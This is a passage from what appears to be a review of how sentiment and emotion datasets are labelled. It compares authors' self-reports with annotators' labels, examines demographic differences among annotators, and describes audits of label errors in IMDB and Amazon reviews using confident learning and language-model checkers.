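People differ in how well they can tell their own emotions apart, and psychologists dispute how well anyone knows their own reasons. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that an author's meaning is at least clearer to the author than to anyone else. The reply is convincing for ordinary sentiment labels, because a guest who has just decided to give a hotel four stars does not need deep self-knowledge to report it. Choosing between "annoyed", "disappointed" and "disapproving" is harder, and an author may do it carelessly.

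Two findings seem to support the objection. Two of the researchers working with Li and colleagues checked the labels authors had given their own posts, with a third settling disagreements, and judged that 9.2% had no reasonable basis in the post. Shu and colleagues gave three emotion experts 213 posts for which the best model and the author had used clearly different words, without telling them which word was the author's. By majority vote, the experts preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the author's for 89.

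Neither result shows that the authors were wrong. Li and colleagues kept the suspicious labels because an outsider can't tell a careless label from a feeling that the post doesn't show. The experts judged which word suited the text better, and a model given only the text should do well at that. The experts also agreed poorly with each other, with a kappa of 0.21. The model's word may be the better label if the target is the attitude the text expresses, but if the target is what the author felt, these posts are examples of plausible misreadings.

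#### Does the question shape the answer?

Author labels don't all measure quite the same thing, because the wording and timing of a question affect authors as well as annotators. Li and colleagues asked authors which emotions a post expressed, up to a year after they wrote it. TalkLife users tagged their mood when they posted, and the chatbot's users had to choose from machine-written options.

The timing of self-reports may greatly affect how well they agree with observers' ratings. In the two speech collections that El-Tawil and colleagues used, observers' ratings of how positive a speaker felt agreed with the speaker's own at 0.35 in the first and 0.78 in the second. Speakers in the first collection rated themselves just after speaking, while those in the second first watched a recording of themselves. El-Tawil and colleagues think this is the likely reason for the difference. Speakers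 who watch a recording see themselves as an observer would, so the higher agreement may mean that their self-reports had moved towards the observers' view. However, the conversations in the second collection were acted, which could also explain the higher agreement, because actors try to make emotions visible.

Third-party labels are also sensitive to how the question is worded, as the experiments on task design show. This sensitivity is therefore a reason to test several wordings rather than to prefer annotators' labels over authors' reports. A gap between the two can come partly from the questions, especially if authors and annotators answered different ones.

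#### Which authors supply labels?

People who volunteer labels are not a random sample of people who write. Borgholt and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to review a film they found exceptionally good or bad, which helps explain the many extreme ratings. The other studies relied on people who agreed to share old posts for payment or who chose to join a site for discussing feelings.

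Self-selection affects which texts are in the collection, but it need not make any individual label wrong. A reviewer who loved the film and gave it a 10 has labelled the review correctly. Hiring annotators to relabel the same reviews would not fix the selection problem. However, annotators can label texts by people who would never answer a survey.

Ma and colleagues argue that collecting labels from authors as they write is practical at scale. Users completed 84% of the surveys they saw. Each answer cost 8 cents and took about ten seconds, compared with an estimated 17 cents for a crowd worker and 19 for an expert. These figures leave out the cost of running a chatbot with thousands of users, and most projects have no way to interrupt an author mid-conversation. Small payments also attract people who want only the money, and the company had to exclude users who sent messages just to trigger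 more questions.

#### When the author is the wrong person to ask

Some projects study how a text affects its readers. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019) describes a collection of poetry whose creators asked for the emotion that readers perceived, not the one the poet expressed. Ma and colleagues accept that judging whether a message is hateful also requires a third party, since its author may see nothing wrong with it. A hotel that wants to know whether a review will put off other guests should likewise ask people who might book a room. Advocates of author labels don't object to this, because the aim in these cases is to measure readers' reactions rather than what the author felt.

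Projects that haven't chosen a target sometimes pick the one with higher agreement, which favours the reader's perspective. *GoodNewsEveryone* also cites research on *EmoBank* that found annotators agreed with each other better when they labelled from that perspective. This is useful when the reader's reaction is the target, but it doesn't justify replacing the author's attitude with the reader's reaction. Readers of the Japanese posts agreed strongly about anger, and that did not make them right about the writers.

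## Comparisons between groups of annotators

Annotators can disagree with each other as well as with the people who wrote the texts, and some of that disagreement may correlate with the annotators' age, gender, politics or ethnic background. If it does, the labels depend on whom a project hires, and collecting more labels from the same pool of annotators will not change that.

### A bias that did not come from annotators

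*Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments on software, not annotators, though some later papers cite it as evidence that annotators' backgrounds affect sentiment labels. The researchers took 121 sentences containing "old", "older" or "oldest" from a community of older bloggers, made a copy of each with "young" in place of "old", and ran all 242 through 15 sentiment tools. Taken together, the tools were 66% more likely to rate a sentence positive if it contained "young", but not significantly less likely to rate it negative. When tested individually, only four of the 15 rated the sentences with "young" significantly more positively.

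To find the source of the bias, Díaz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on more than a million tweets whose labels came from emoticons. On 169 new pairs of sentences, the predicted probability of positive sentiment averaged 0.067 higher for the "young" version. When they left out the 13,781 training tweets that contained "young" or "old", about 1% of the data, the gap fell to 0.006.

No annotator had labelled those tweets, and every label could have been correct, since people who tweet about getting old may be unhappy about it. The classifier learned to associate the word with unhappiness and applied that association to sentences that expressed none. Hiring older annotators would not fix this problem. Díaz and colleagues add that older people often absorb negative views of ageing, so a model trained on data from older people could also be biased.

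### Age and gender in ratings of video clips

*Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling* (Ding, You and colleagues, 2022) compared groups of annotators using 500 short clips of people talking to a camera from MOSEI, a standard collection of YouTube videos. Annotators saw each clip in one of four forms: the full clip, the picture alone, the sound alone or a transcript. The final sample was 886 people in the United States, who each rated 30 randomly chosen items on a scale from −3 to 3. They were told to rate the speaker's attitude to the topic, not their own opinion.

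The researchers analysed the ratings with a mixed-effects model, a regression that accounts for differences in how positive the clips are and how generously the annotators rate. Each additional year of age raised ratings by 0.0045 points, so a 60-year-old would rate the same clip 0.18 points higher than a 20-year-old. Gender shifted ratings by 0.066 points, with a standard error of 0.032. Both effects are statistically significant but small on a scale whose ends are six points apart. Ethnicity had no significant effect by itself.

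Ding and colleagues then asked how much the choice of annotators could change a model's measured accuracy. They scored three models trained on MOSEI's original labels against the new labels, without retraining them. To simulate different pools of annotators, they divided the annotators into 16 groups by age and gender and varied each group's weight. One set of weights matched the US population. A computer search found two other sets, one that brought the new labels as close as possible to the original ones and one that moved them as far away as possible.

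| Labels used for scoring | MulT | MAG-BERT | MAG-XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 79.1% | 81.1% | 86.1% |
| New labels, closest mix | 77.8% | 75.6% | 76.6% |
| New labels, US population mix | 77.0% | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| New labels, farthest mix | 72.9% | 71.5% | 72.9% |

The fall from 77.8% to 72.9% that the paper emphasises is a worst case and probably overstates the effect of demographics. Each clip had about 15 ratings for 16 groups, or roughly one per group. A mix that relies on a few small groups therefore uses very few ratings per clip, and random rating errors alone would make its labels differ from the originals. The US population mix is more realistic and lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points compared with the closest mix.

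Replacing the original annotators made a larger difference than varying the mix of new ones. MAG-XLNet lost almost ten points even with the mix closest to the original, and its lead over the older MulT disappeared. Ding and colleagues suggest that the newer models had learned patterns specific to the original labels. The new annotators also had not seen the training videos shown to the original ones, which could explain part of the drop.

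### A permutation test for gender

Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, looked for gender differences in four existing datasets. The sentiment data came from the project on age that also produced the experiments by Díaz and colleagues. About 1,500 people had used a five-point scale, from very negative to very positive, to label tweets containing "young" or "old" and blog posts about ageing.

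The men appeared to choose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often, while the women more often chose neutral or the extremes. Any two groups of people will differ a little by chance, so the researchers used a permutation test to check whether this difference was larger than chance would produce:

1. For each of the two "somewhat" labels, find the gap between the share of women's labels and the share of men's labels, and add the two gaps together.
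2. Shuffle the genders among the annotators, keeping the groups the same size, and calculate the total again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled total is larger than the real one. That share is the p-value.

Suppose women gave the first label to 20% of texts and the second to 24%, while men gave them to 22% and 27%. The gaps would be two and three percentage points, for a total of five. If 200 of the 10,000 shuffles gave a larger total, the p-value would be 0.02. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

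The test shuffles annotators rather than individual labels because each annotator gave about 40 labels, and those are not independent. If an annotator dislikes extreme answers and avoids them throughout, shuffling individual labels would count that one habit as 40 separate pieces of evidence about gender.

| Task | Women | Men | Items | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets and blog posts | 744 | 736 | 14,071 | 0.021 |
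| Similarity of two words | 157 | 196 | 498 | 0.053 |
| Relatedness of two words | 157 | 196 | 498 | 0.791 |
| Whether a writer believes a claim | 211 | 282 | 1,200 | 0.759 |
| Emotions and positivity in headlines | 3 | 3 | 1,000 | 0.275–0.611 |

These p-values include a correction for the number of tests. Only the sentiment task showed a significant difference, but this doesn't show that gender matters more for sentiment than for the other tasks. The sentiment data had by far the most annotators, which makes small differences easier to detect. The headlines had only six annotators, three men and three women. Six people can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, including the real split, so by the usual count the uncorrected p-value could never fall below 0.10. The men chose ratings near zero more often, but Biester and colleagues warn that one or two unusual annotators could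 account for that.

The sentiment result is uncertain. Biester and colleagues tested the "somewhat" labels after seeing in a bar chart that men used them more. Shuffled data would also contain some striking pattern, so a fair test would have to search every shuffle for whatever pattern stood out there. They also tested only whether the difference exists. With so many annotators, even a difference too small to affect a model could be statistically significant.

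A further analysis found no sign that men or women agreed more with annotators of their own gender. On most tasks, annotators tended to agree more with the combined label from the whole pool than with the combined label from their own gender. Biester and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of labels in the whole pool, which apparently mattered more than the annotators' gender.

### Whose labels a majority vote discards

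A majority vote could still overrule some annotators much more often than others. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) examined this with the same sentiment data in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*. They reduced the five-point labels to positive or negative, took a majority vote on each text, and calculated kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels.

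More than 450 of the 1,481 annotators had very low agreement with the majority. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a significant difference. The averages for moderates (0.42), conservatives (0.40) and liberals (0.38) did not differ significantly, nor did those for men and women. The lack of a significant gender difference is compatible with the result of Biester and colleagues, because merging "somewhat" and "very" into a single positive or negative label removes any difference in how often people choose one over the other.

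The racial gap is less certain than its p-value of 0.03 suggests. The reported statistics imply about 2,390 scores, but the dataset had only 1,481 annotators, so the analysis may have counted some people more than once.

Annotators can also have low agreement without interpreting the texts differently. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that noisy labels explain some of the low scores, and chance affects the scores too, because a kappa based on about 40 texts is imprecise.

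#### Why the group average predicts so little

Scores varied far more within each group than between the groups. The standard deviation was 0.26 among White annotators and 0.27 among Black annotators, about five times the 0.05 gap between the group averages. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black annotator would agree with the majority more closely than a randomly chosen White annotator about 45% of the time. Knowing an annotator's race would therefore hardly help predict whether that person will be outvoted.

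*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, warns of the ecological fallacy, which is inferring facts about individuals from facts about their group. A project would commit this fallacy if it gave an annotator's labels less weight because their group has low average agreement. Measuring each annotator's agreement directly, on texts that everybody labels, is fairer and more informative.

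### What a balanced pool changes

Before Ding and colleagues restricted recruitment, women supplied 79% of the ratings and people aged 30 or under supplied 85%. The researchers then opened the task only to groups they had too few of. These recruits took longer to find, but they brought the figures down to 73% and 67%.

Based on the measured effects, further balancing the annotators by reducing the share of women from 73% to 50% would change the average rating by 0.015 points (0.23 × 0.066). Recruiting annotators 20 years older on average would raise it by 0.09 points. Neither change would alter many labels, although the effect could be larger for more divisive material.

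Balancing the annotator pool changes whose views the average represents, but it doesn't make any annotator more accurate or consistent. If an annotator reads every mention of price as a complaint, their labels stay the same whoever else the project hires. Other annotators' labels on the same text can outweigh theirs, but that can happen in an unbalanced pool too.

A balanced pool of annotators doesn't guarantee a balanced set of labels for each text. If half the annotators are women and the project assigns three people to each text at random, about a quarter of the texts will be labeled only by women or only by men. A project that needs labels from both groups on every text has to assign annotators by gender or collect many more labels per text.

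### Traits that matter only for some texts

Two groups can give the same average rating and still disagree about particular texts. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) looked for such cases in four English datasets about hate speech, offensiveness and toxicity. They combined annotators' traits with measurable features of the texts, such as the number of slurs or names, and estimated which traits, features and combinations affected the ratings. Their model also gave every annotator and every text a separate baseline.

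In two of the datasets, no annotator trait had a reliable effect by itself. An earlier analysis of one of them had found such effects, and Maurer and colleagues think the annotator baselines may explain the difference. That dataset had 262 annotators with about 50 labels each. Without a baseline for each person, a few strict older annotators can make older people in general seem strict.

Some combinations did matter. In the same dataset, hateful words affected the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. In the other dataset, the oldest conservatives gave lower hate-speech ratings than younger conservatives, while the oldest liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. An analysis of age alone would have averaged these opposite effects and found little difference.

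Some differences between groups reflect which texts the annotators received rather than how they read them. In one dataset, Hindu annotators gave low ratings to texts with many misspellings and slang words, but they had happened to receive more of those texts. Maurer and colleagues call this an artefact of sampling. The same problem would arise if Dana rated reviews of luxury hotels and Eli rated reviews of hostels.

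To test whether the effects would recur with new annotators, the researchers also split the 4,309 annotators of a third dataset at random into two halves with similar traits and analysed each half separately. About half of the effects appeared in both. A project team that finds a group difference in one sample should therefore check for it in another before changing its labels.

These datasets aren't labeled for sentiment, and people have more reason to disagree about insults aimed at their own group than about hotel reviews. Similar combinations could still occur in reviews. For example, younger and older annotators might agree on almost everything except reviews that use "sick" as praise, and comparing their average ratings would probably miss that difference.

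### Different disagreements behind the same votes

Annotators can interpret a text the same way and still label it differently. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) examines the separate labels that three research assistants gave to 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. The assistants could choose up to three of eight emotions for each passage. The two who labelled most of the book named the same emotion first for 42% of passages but shared at least one emotion for 62%, so part of the apparent disagreement was only about which emotion to enter first.

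The third assistant named an emotion for only 184 passages. When Öhman and colleagues counted blank answers as judgements that no emotion was present, this assistant's agreement with the first was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 184 labelled passages, it was 0.39. Those passages may have been easier, since the other two assistants also agreed more on them, but much of the original gap came from missing answers.

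Annotators also differ in how many labels they choose. In *GoEmotions*, a collection of Reddit comments with emotion labels, Öhman and colleagues compared 76 annotators with others who had labelled the same comments. The middle half of the 76 differed from the others by no more than 0.12 labels per comment, but one person chose 1.9 more on average. It would be a mistake to treat that person's extra labels as a distinctive view of each comment.

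In a third dataset, annotators rated the strength of six emotions from 0 to 3. They disagreed roughly twice as much about whether fear was present as about whether anger was. Among those who saw a given emotion, though, disagreement about its strength was similar for all six. The gender difference in sentiment labels that Biester and colleagues found may partly be a difference over how strong the sentiment was rather than whether it was positive or negative.

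Combining annotators' labels hides whether they saw two emotions together or disagreed about which one was present. Suppose one annotator sees both fear and anticipation in a passage, another sees only fear, and a third sees no emotion. Two thirds chose fear and one third chose anticipation. The shares would be the same if two annotators saw only fear and the third saw only anticipation, even though nobody would then think the emotions occur together. Publishing the shares preserves more information than publishing the majority label, but distinguishing these cases requires each annotator's labels.

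### Errors or legitimate readings

Perspectivism is the view that datasets and models should represent annotators' different interpretations instead of reducing them to a single gold label. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend releasing each annotator's labels anonymously, with background information where this is safe, and documenting how the project recruited and assigned annotators. Anyone who uses the data can then decide whether and how to combine the labels. They can't do this if only the majority vote is published, because the individual labels can't be recovered from it.

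Perspectivists also object to treating gold labels as authoritative. *Discipline and Label* (2024) argues that instructions to annotators reflect the values of whoever commissions the labels, often a small group in large technology companies and leading institutions. If so, labels that follow the instructions perfectly may still represent only one view of what counts as negative or offensive. Majority voting has a similar weakness when most annotators come from one group, because they can outvote the others even on texts that the others understand better.

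The main objection to keeping every label is that it also keeps the mistakes. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks. If an annotator labels the same review positive one day and negative the next, the two labels don't represent two perspectives. Stable differences between groups aren't necessarily legitimate either, since a whole group can misread a text in the same way, and *NUTMEG*'s group labels would preserve that error.

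Other objections are practical. Maurer and colleagues support perspectivism but acknowledge that research groups with little funding can't afford many labels for every text. They suggest spending the money selectively, for example by having many women of different backgrounds label texts that contain slurs against women. Detailed background information about annotators can make them easier to identify. Many users also eventually need one answer, such as whether to flag a review for a manager, so somebody has to decide how much each view should count. Xu and Jurgens note that researchers studying fairness in this area mostly describe differences between groups without saying which outcome would be fair.

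These objections are stronger against treating every label as correct than against keeping every label. A project that has already collected five labels per text can store them at almost no extra cost, and it needs them both to detect careless annotators and to study differences of perspective. Whether a particular difference is an error depends on what the labels are meant to measure.

Suppose older annotators tend to label the hotel review about the fire alarm positive and younger ones tend to label it negative. If the target is one reader's reaction, both groups may be right, and a majority vote would replace some people's true reactions with other people's. A balanced pool helps most when the target is the average reader's reaction. Every honest label is then useful evidence, but the project should weight the labels to match the review's expected readers.

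If the target is the guest's attitude, the younger annotators are wrong even if they make up 90% of the pool, because the guest gave four stars. The best weights in that case bring the labels closest to what authors report. Matching annotators to authors by age, gender and race helped only slightly in the experiment by Li and colleagues, so annotators' measured accuracy is a better basis for the weights than their demographic group. If the target is the attitude that the text expresses, readers who know the dialect or the kind of joke deserve more weight, whether or not they are in the majority.

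Ding and colleagues asked annotators for the speaker's attitude. When older and younger people rated the same clip differently, at least one group must have misjudged that attitude, but the experiment had no reports from speakers to show which. The researchers suggest matching annotators to the people who will use the model. This would suit a model meant to predict how those users react to a video, but a model meant to recognise what speakers feel could learn the same misreadings that users make.

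Publishing each annotator's labels separately does not let later users freely change what the labels measure. If annotators rated what a speaker seemed to feel, their individual ratings still don't measure how viewers reacted. Researchers who want a dataset to serve both purposes have to ask annotators both questions.

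## Audits of published sentiment datasets

Many published sentiment datasets have only one label per text, so auditors can't look for mistakes by comparing annotators. Checking every label by hand would mean labelling the whole dataset again. Auditors instead use a model to pick out the labels that look least likely, then ask people to check those.

An audit also needs a definition of a labeling error. Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, call a label incorrect if the text has one true label and the dataset gives a different one. An ambiguous text has no single true label, so choosing one plausible label over another is not in itself an error. Auditors of sentiment datasets have found it hard to distinguish incorrect labels from ambiguous texts.

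### How confident learning picks out suspects

The best-known audit of sentiment data used a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe. It needs only the texts, their labels and a classifier that outputs probabilities:

1. Split the reviews into, say, five parts. Train the classifier on four of them and use it to estimate the probability of each label for the reviews in the fifth. Repeat until every part has been the fifth one. These probabilities are "out-of-sample", which means that the classifier never trained on the label it is judging and can't have memorised it.
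2. Set a threshold for each class. For "positive", this is the average probability of "positive" among the reviews labelled positive.
3. Find each review's likely label, which is the most probable class among those that reach their thresholds. If no class does, leave the review out of the count.
4. Count the reviews with each combination of given and likely label. Scale up each row of this matrix to make up for the reviews left out. The share of reviews whose two labels differ is the estimated error rate.
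5. Rank the reviews by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other. The reviews with the lowest margins are the suspects, and the estimated error rate determines how many to take.

Here is the method applied to eight invented hotel reviews:

| Review | Given label | Probability of positive | Probability of negative | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
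| 1. "Spotless room, kind staff" | Positive | 0.97 | 0.03 | Positive |
| 2. "We'll be back next year" | Positive | 0.95 | 0.05 | Positive |
| 3. "Great breakfast" | Positive | 0.90 | 0.10 | Positive |
| 4. "Save your money" | Positive | 0.18 | 0.82 | Negative |
| 5. "Dirty sheets, rude porter" | Negative | 0.10 | 0.90 | Negative |
| 6. "The lift was broken all week" | Negative | 0.30 | 0.70 | Negative |
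| 7. "Nice pool, shame about the noise" | Negative | 0.65 | 0.35 | None |
| 8. "Loved every minute" | Negative | 0.95 | 0.05 | Positive |

The threshold for "positive" is the average of 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.18, which is 0.75. The threshold for "negative" is the average of 0.90, 0.70, 0.35 and 0.05, which is 0.50. Review 7 reaches neither threshold, so it is not flagged. A simpler method would flag it because "positive" is its more probable class, at 0.65, but that is low for a positive review in this collection. The thresholds matter most when one class dominates. In the Amazon data that Northcutt and colleagues used, 79% of reviews had five stars, and a classifier trained on such data can easily predict five stars too often.

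| | Likely positive | Likely negative |
|---|---|---|
| Given positive | 3 | 1 |
| Given negative | 1 | 2 |

The count includes only three of the four reviews labelled negative, so the auditor multiplies the second row by 4/3. The estimated number of errors is 1 + 1.33 = 2.33 out of eight, and the auditor sends two reviews to the checkers, review 8 (margin −0.90) and review 4 (margin −0.64).

The Amazon reviews suspected of having wrong labels included one-star reviews full of praise and a five-star review that told readers not to waste their money. Another reviewer wrote "I gave this 5 stars under duress" and would have preferred to give three. The method did badly on sarcasm and predicted five stars for a one-star review that read "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b".

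Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning finds all the wrong labels and flags no correct ones if the classifier's probabilities are not too far off and the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Dawid–Skene relies on an assumption similar to the second condition, and sarcastic reviews can violate both.

### The first audit of IMDB and Amazon reviews

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to ten well-known datasets, including the IMDB film reviews and a collection of Amazon reviews. The labels in both came from reviewers' star ratings. The researchers removed two- and four-star reviews from the Amazon data, which are easily confused with those one star lower or higher.

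Five crowd workers checked each suspect, and the audit counted a label as an error if fewer than three of them chose it.

| | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews in the audit | 25,000 | 9,996,437 |
| Flagged as suspect | 1,310 | 533,249 |
| Checked by workers | 1,310 | 1,000 |
| Counted as errors | 725 | 732 |
| – most workers chose the same other label | 173 | 302 |
| – no label had a majority | 552 | 430 |
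| Estimated error rate | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Most of these "errors" are reviews on which the workers could not agree. If only reviews for which a majority chose another label were counted, the error rates would be 0.7% for IMDB and 1.6% for Amazon. The others may be ambiguous rather than mislabeled.

The rule also makes careless checking look like confirmation that the labels are wrong. If five workers clicked at random on positive, neutral or negative, three or more would choose the given label only 21% of the time, so the audit would count 79% of the labels as errors. It counted 73% of the suspect Amazon labels as errors.

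### Checking the checkers

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, found signs of this problem. Agreement among the first audit's workers, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people), was 0.131 for IMDB and only 0.014 for Amazon. The workers had spent an average of at most five seconds on each review.

The researchers had new workers recheck the same suspect reviews. Applicants had to pass a short test, and the researchers mixed questions with known answers into the work so they could remove anyone who stopped paying attention. They also recruited only in six mainly English-speaking countries and aimed to pay $10 an hour instead of $7.20. Kappa rose to 0.464 for IMDB and 0.556 for Amazon. Because the reviews were the same, their difficulty cannot explain the first audit's low agreement, which was likely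 due to poor checking.

| Verdict on the label | IMDB, first check | IMDB, second check | Amazon, first check | Amazon, second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 585 | 769 | 268 | 490 |
| No majority | 552 | 358 | 430 | 153 |
| Wrong, with a clear replacement | 173 | 183 | 302 | 357 |

The new verdicts lower the first audit's estimated error rate from 2.9% to 2.2% for IMDB and from 3.9% to 2.7% for Amazon. The number of clear errors rose slightly in both datasets.

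The first verdicts on individual Amazon reviews were unreliable, though the totals do not show it. Of the 302 labels that the first workers had clearly rejected, the second group accepted 117. The two checks agreed on whether a label was an error for 57% of the suspect Amazon labels, compared with about 50% expected by chance. For IMDB, they agreed on 76%, compared with 49% by chance. The first audit's list of Amazon errors is therefore a poor basis for correcting individual labels.

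The second check was better but still imperfect. Chong and colleagues had experts judge 100 of the reviews without seeing the earlier verdicts. The first group of workers agreed with the experts on 52 reviews, and the second group agreed with them on 72. The experts disagreed with one another about 21. The second group's most common mistake, made 17 times, was to accept labels that the experts had rejected or disagreed about, so the revised error rates may be somewhat too low. The second group also took only about half the time that an average reader would need to read the reviews.

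#### A stronger model finds more suspects

The first audit had used a simple classifier based on word vectors. Chong and colleagues replaced it with DeBERTa, a language model that had learned from a large body of general text before they trained it further on the reviews. They ranked the reviews by loss:

loss = −log(probability of the given label)

A label with a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a loss of 3.0. Checkers review the labels with the highest losses first and stop when the budget runs out. In the version that worked best, each probability was the average from three models.

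For IMDB, both methods supplied 1,310 suspects from the same 25,000 reviews.

| Source of suspects | Checkers | Clear errors | No majority | Share of all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | First group | 173 | 552 | 2.9% |
| Confident learning | Second group | 183 | 358 | 2.2% |
| Pretrained models | Second group | 328 | 581 | 3.6% |

In the Amazon dataset, the share of suspect labels that checkers counted as errors rose from about half to 66%. The original estimate of a 2.9% error rate for IMDB is not far off, but this is partly luck, because the first audit counted too many of its suspect labels as errors and missed many other doubtful ones.

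Even 3.6% is a minimum for the share of labels that readers would dispute, because nobody checked the remaining reviews. Northcutt and colleagues did check unflagged labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Experts found problems with 41% of the labels that confident learning had flagged and 16% of those it had not. Because most images were unflagged, including them raised the estimated error rate from 6% to nearly 20%. Reviews may be different, but checking a few hundred unflagged ones would show how much the sentiment audits missed.

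### Audits since 2025

Newer audits give checkers more information or use a large language model as the checker. They have mostly examined social media posts, and their results do not replace the estimates for IMDB and Amazon.

Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report the highest error rate, 23.3%, in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*. They took 120 tweets from a 2016 dataset that labels sentiment towards a topic, such as a football club, as positive or negative. For each tweet, they collected two more by the same user, on the same topic where possible. Three of the researchers then judged the user's attitude from all three tweets, with an agreement (alpha) of 0.71, and settled their differences by discussion. They concluded that 28 of the original labels were wrong.

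This does not mean that a quarter of all sentiment labels are wrong. The sample was small, and the researchers chose it to include both positive and negative tweets on each topic where they could. The original annotators also judged a single tweet, while the new labels describe the user's lasting attitude, which the researchers assumed stays the same across tweets. A devoted fan can write an angry tweet after a defeat, and "negative" would be the right label for that tweet. Some corrections are also debatable. The researchers changed the label of a tweet about Amazon's Prime Day sale from negative to positive because the user's other tweets praised the deals, but all three tweets read like news headlines with links and may express no personal opinion.

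Xiao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Phi-4. Given all three tweets, the models matched 89% to 93% of the new labels but only 77% to 78% of the original ones. This is weak evidence that the new labels are right, because the models had the same extra tweets as the researchers and were told to assume that the user's sentiment was the same in each. The extra tweets do matter, since the models matched only 72% to 74% of the new labels when given the original tweet alone.

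#### Language models as checkers

A language model that simply relabels each text will treat every unusual reading as a mistake. Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, wanted to reject only unreasonable labels, those for which someone who disagreed could see no valid argument. They put a text and its existing label among the examples in a prompt, then asked the model to label the same text. The model should copy the label if it is at all plausible. If the model gives a different answer, the label is suspect and the new answer is a possible correction.

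Researchers tested whether language models could check labels by replacing some of the labels in emotion datasets, including GoEmotions, with random ones. Larger models, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, copied most of the original labels but few of the random ones. Smaller models also copied many of the random labels, which would make them poor checkers.

The models rejected combined labels more often than individual annotators' labels, possibly because voting on each emotion separately can produce a combination that nobody chose. If one annotator picks joy and fear, another joy and surprise, and a third fear and surprise, each emotion gets two votes out of three, so the combined label contains all three emotions.

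In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) used a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check 240 texts from GoEmotions, XED (film subtitles) and BRIGHTER (social media posts). They used its answers to revise 62 training texts, but this did not consistently improve the classifiers they trained. They deliberately chose mostly suspicious texts to check, so the results do not give an error rate for any of the three datasets.

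Their main experiment shows why an auditor needs to know a dataset's rules. They trained one model with a separate output for each dataset and compared the outputs on the same 2,765 BRIGHTER posts. The BRIGHTER output marked 71% of the posts as fearful and the GoEmotions output marked 8%, although both ranked the posts in much the same order. For surprise, the outputs also ranked the posts differently. BRIGHTER's annotators had marked surprise in 66 of the 103 posts that the BRIGHTER output ranked in the top quarter and the XED output ranked in the bottom quarter, but in only one of the 28 posts where the rankings were reversed. An auditor who used an XED classifier to check BRIGHTER would therefore flag many labels that fit the way BRIGHTER's annotators used the word "surprise".

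When a model disagrees with a label, the fault can also lie in the annotation instructions. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, reviewed a language model's errors on two published annotation schemes and found rules that were vague or contradicted each other. Rewriting those rules reduced errors on new texts, although some of the changes helped only one of the two models tested. Correcting individual labels would have left the faulty rules in place for the next annotators.

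### When a disputed label is right

A checker's verdict in an audit is another third-party label. For datasets built from star ratings, checkers compare the rating a reviewer gave with the sentiment they infer from the review, and they count the rating as wrong if the two differ. This makes sense only if the labels are meant to capture the attitude that the text expresses.

One of the IMDB errors that Chong and colleagues report is a review labelled positive, which means the reviewer gave the film at least seven stars out of ten. The reviewer calls the film well produced but disappointing and ends the verdict with "So the form was good, but the content pretty horrible." The workers labelled the review negative, as most readers probably would. But the reviewer may have cared enough about the photography and the soundtrack to give the film a seven. If so, "positive" correctly records the reviewer's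 opinion, and changing the label would add an error.

Such cases could account for many of the disputed labels, since the readers' average guess in the experiment by Borgholt and colleagues was off by more than two points for about one film rating in twenty. A gap that large does not always turn a positive rating into a negative one, but it shows that readers can dispute a few per cent of labels even if every reviewer chose the right number of stars.

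Some star ratings are clearly wrong. The reviewer who gave five stars "under duress" said so in the review, and someone who writes "Loved every minute" beside a single star has probably misread the scale. Converting stars into categories can also create disputes. Workers judged a three-star complaint about a thinner kitchen sponge negative, but the dataset counts all three-star reviews as neutral. The customer's rating may have been accurate and the conversion too crude. None of these audits asked the reviewers, which would be the surest way to tell these cases apart.

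#### Errors that the checking model shares

In datasets labelled by annotators, the most serious mistakes may never reach a checker. Suppose annotators who skim for keywords have labelled every sarcastic review containing "wonderful" as positive. A classifier trained on four fifths of the data will learn the same mistake and repeat it on the remaining fifth. It might give one of these reviews a 95% probability of being positive, which would put it near the bottom of the list of labels to check. Holding back a review's own label does not help if thousands of other labels contain the same mistake.

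Chong and colleagues found evidence of this in a different task, part-of-speech tagging of tweets, for which they had both crowd and expert labels. They selected as many suspect labels as there were errors. When the errors came mainly from individual annotators who disagreed with the experts, 66% of the suspect labels were wrong. When the majority of the crowd had made the errors, only 48% were wrong, even though such errors were four times as common in the data and so should have been easier to find.

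A large language model that has not been trained on a dataset can catch habits peculiar to the dataset's annotators, but not misreadings that the model shares with them. Human checkers have the same weakness. If a classifier misses the sarcasm in a one-star review and flags its label as an error, and most of the five workers who check the label also miss the sarcasm, the audit will replace a correct label with a wrong one.

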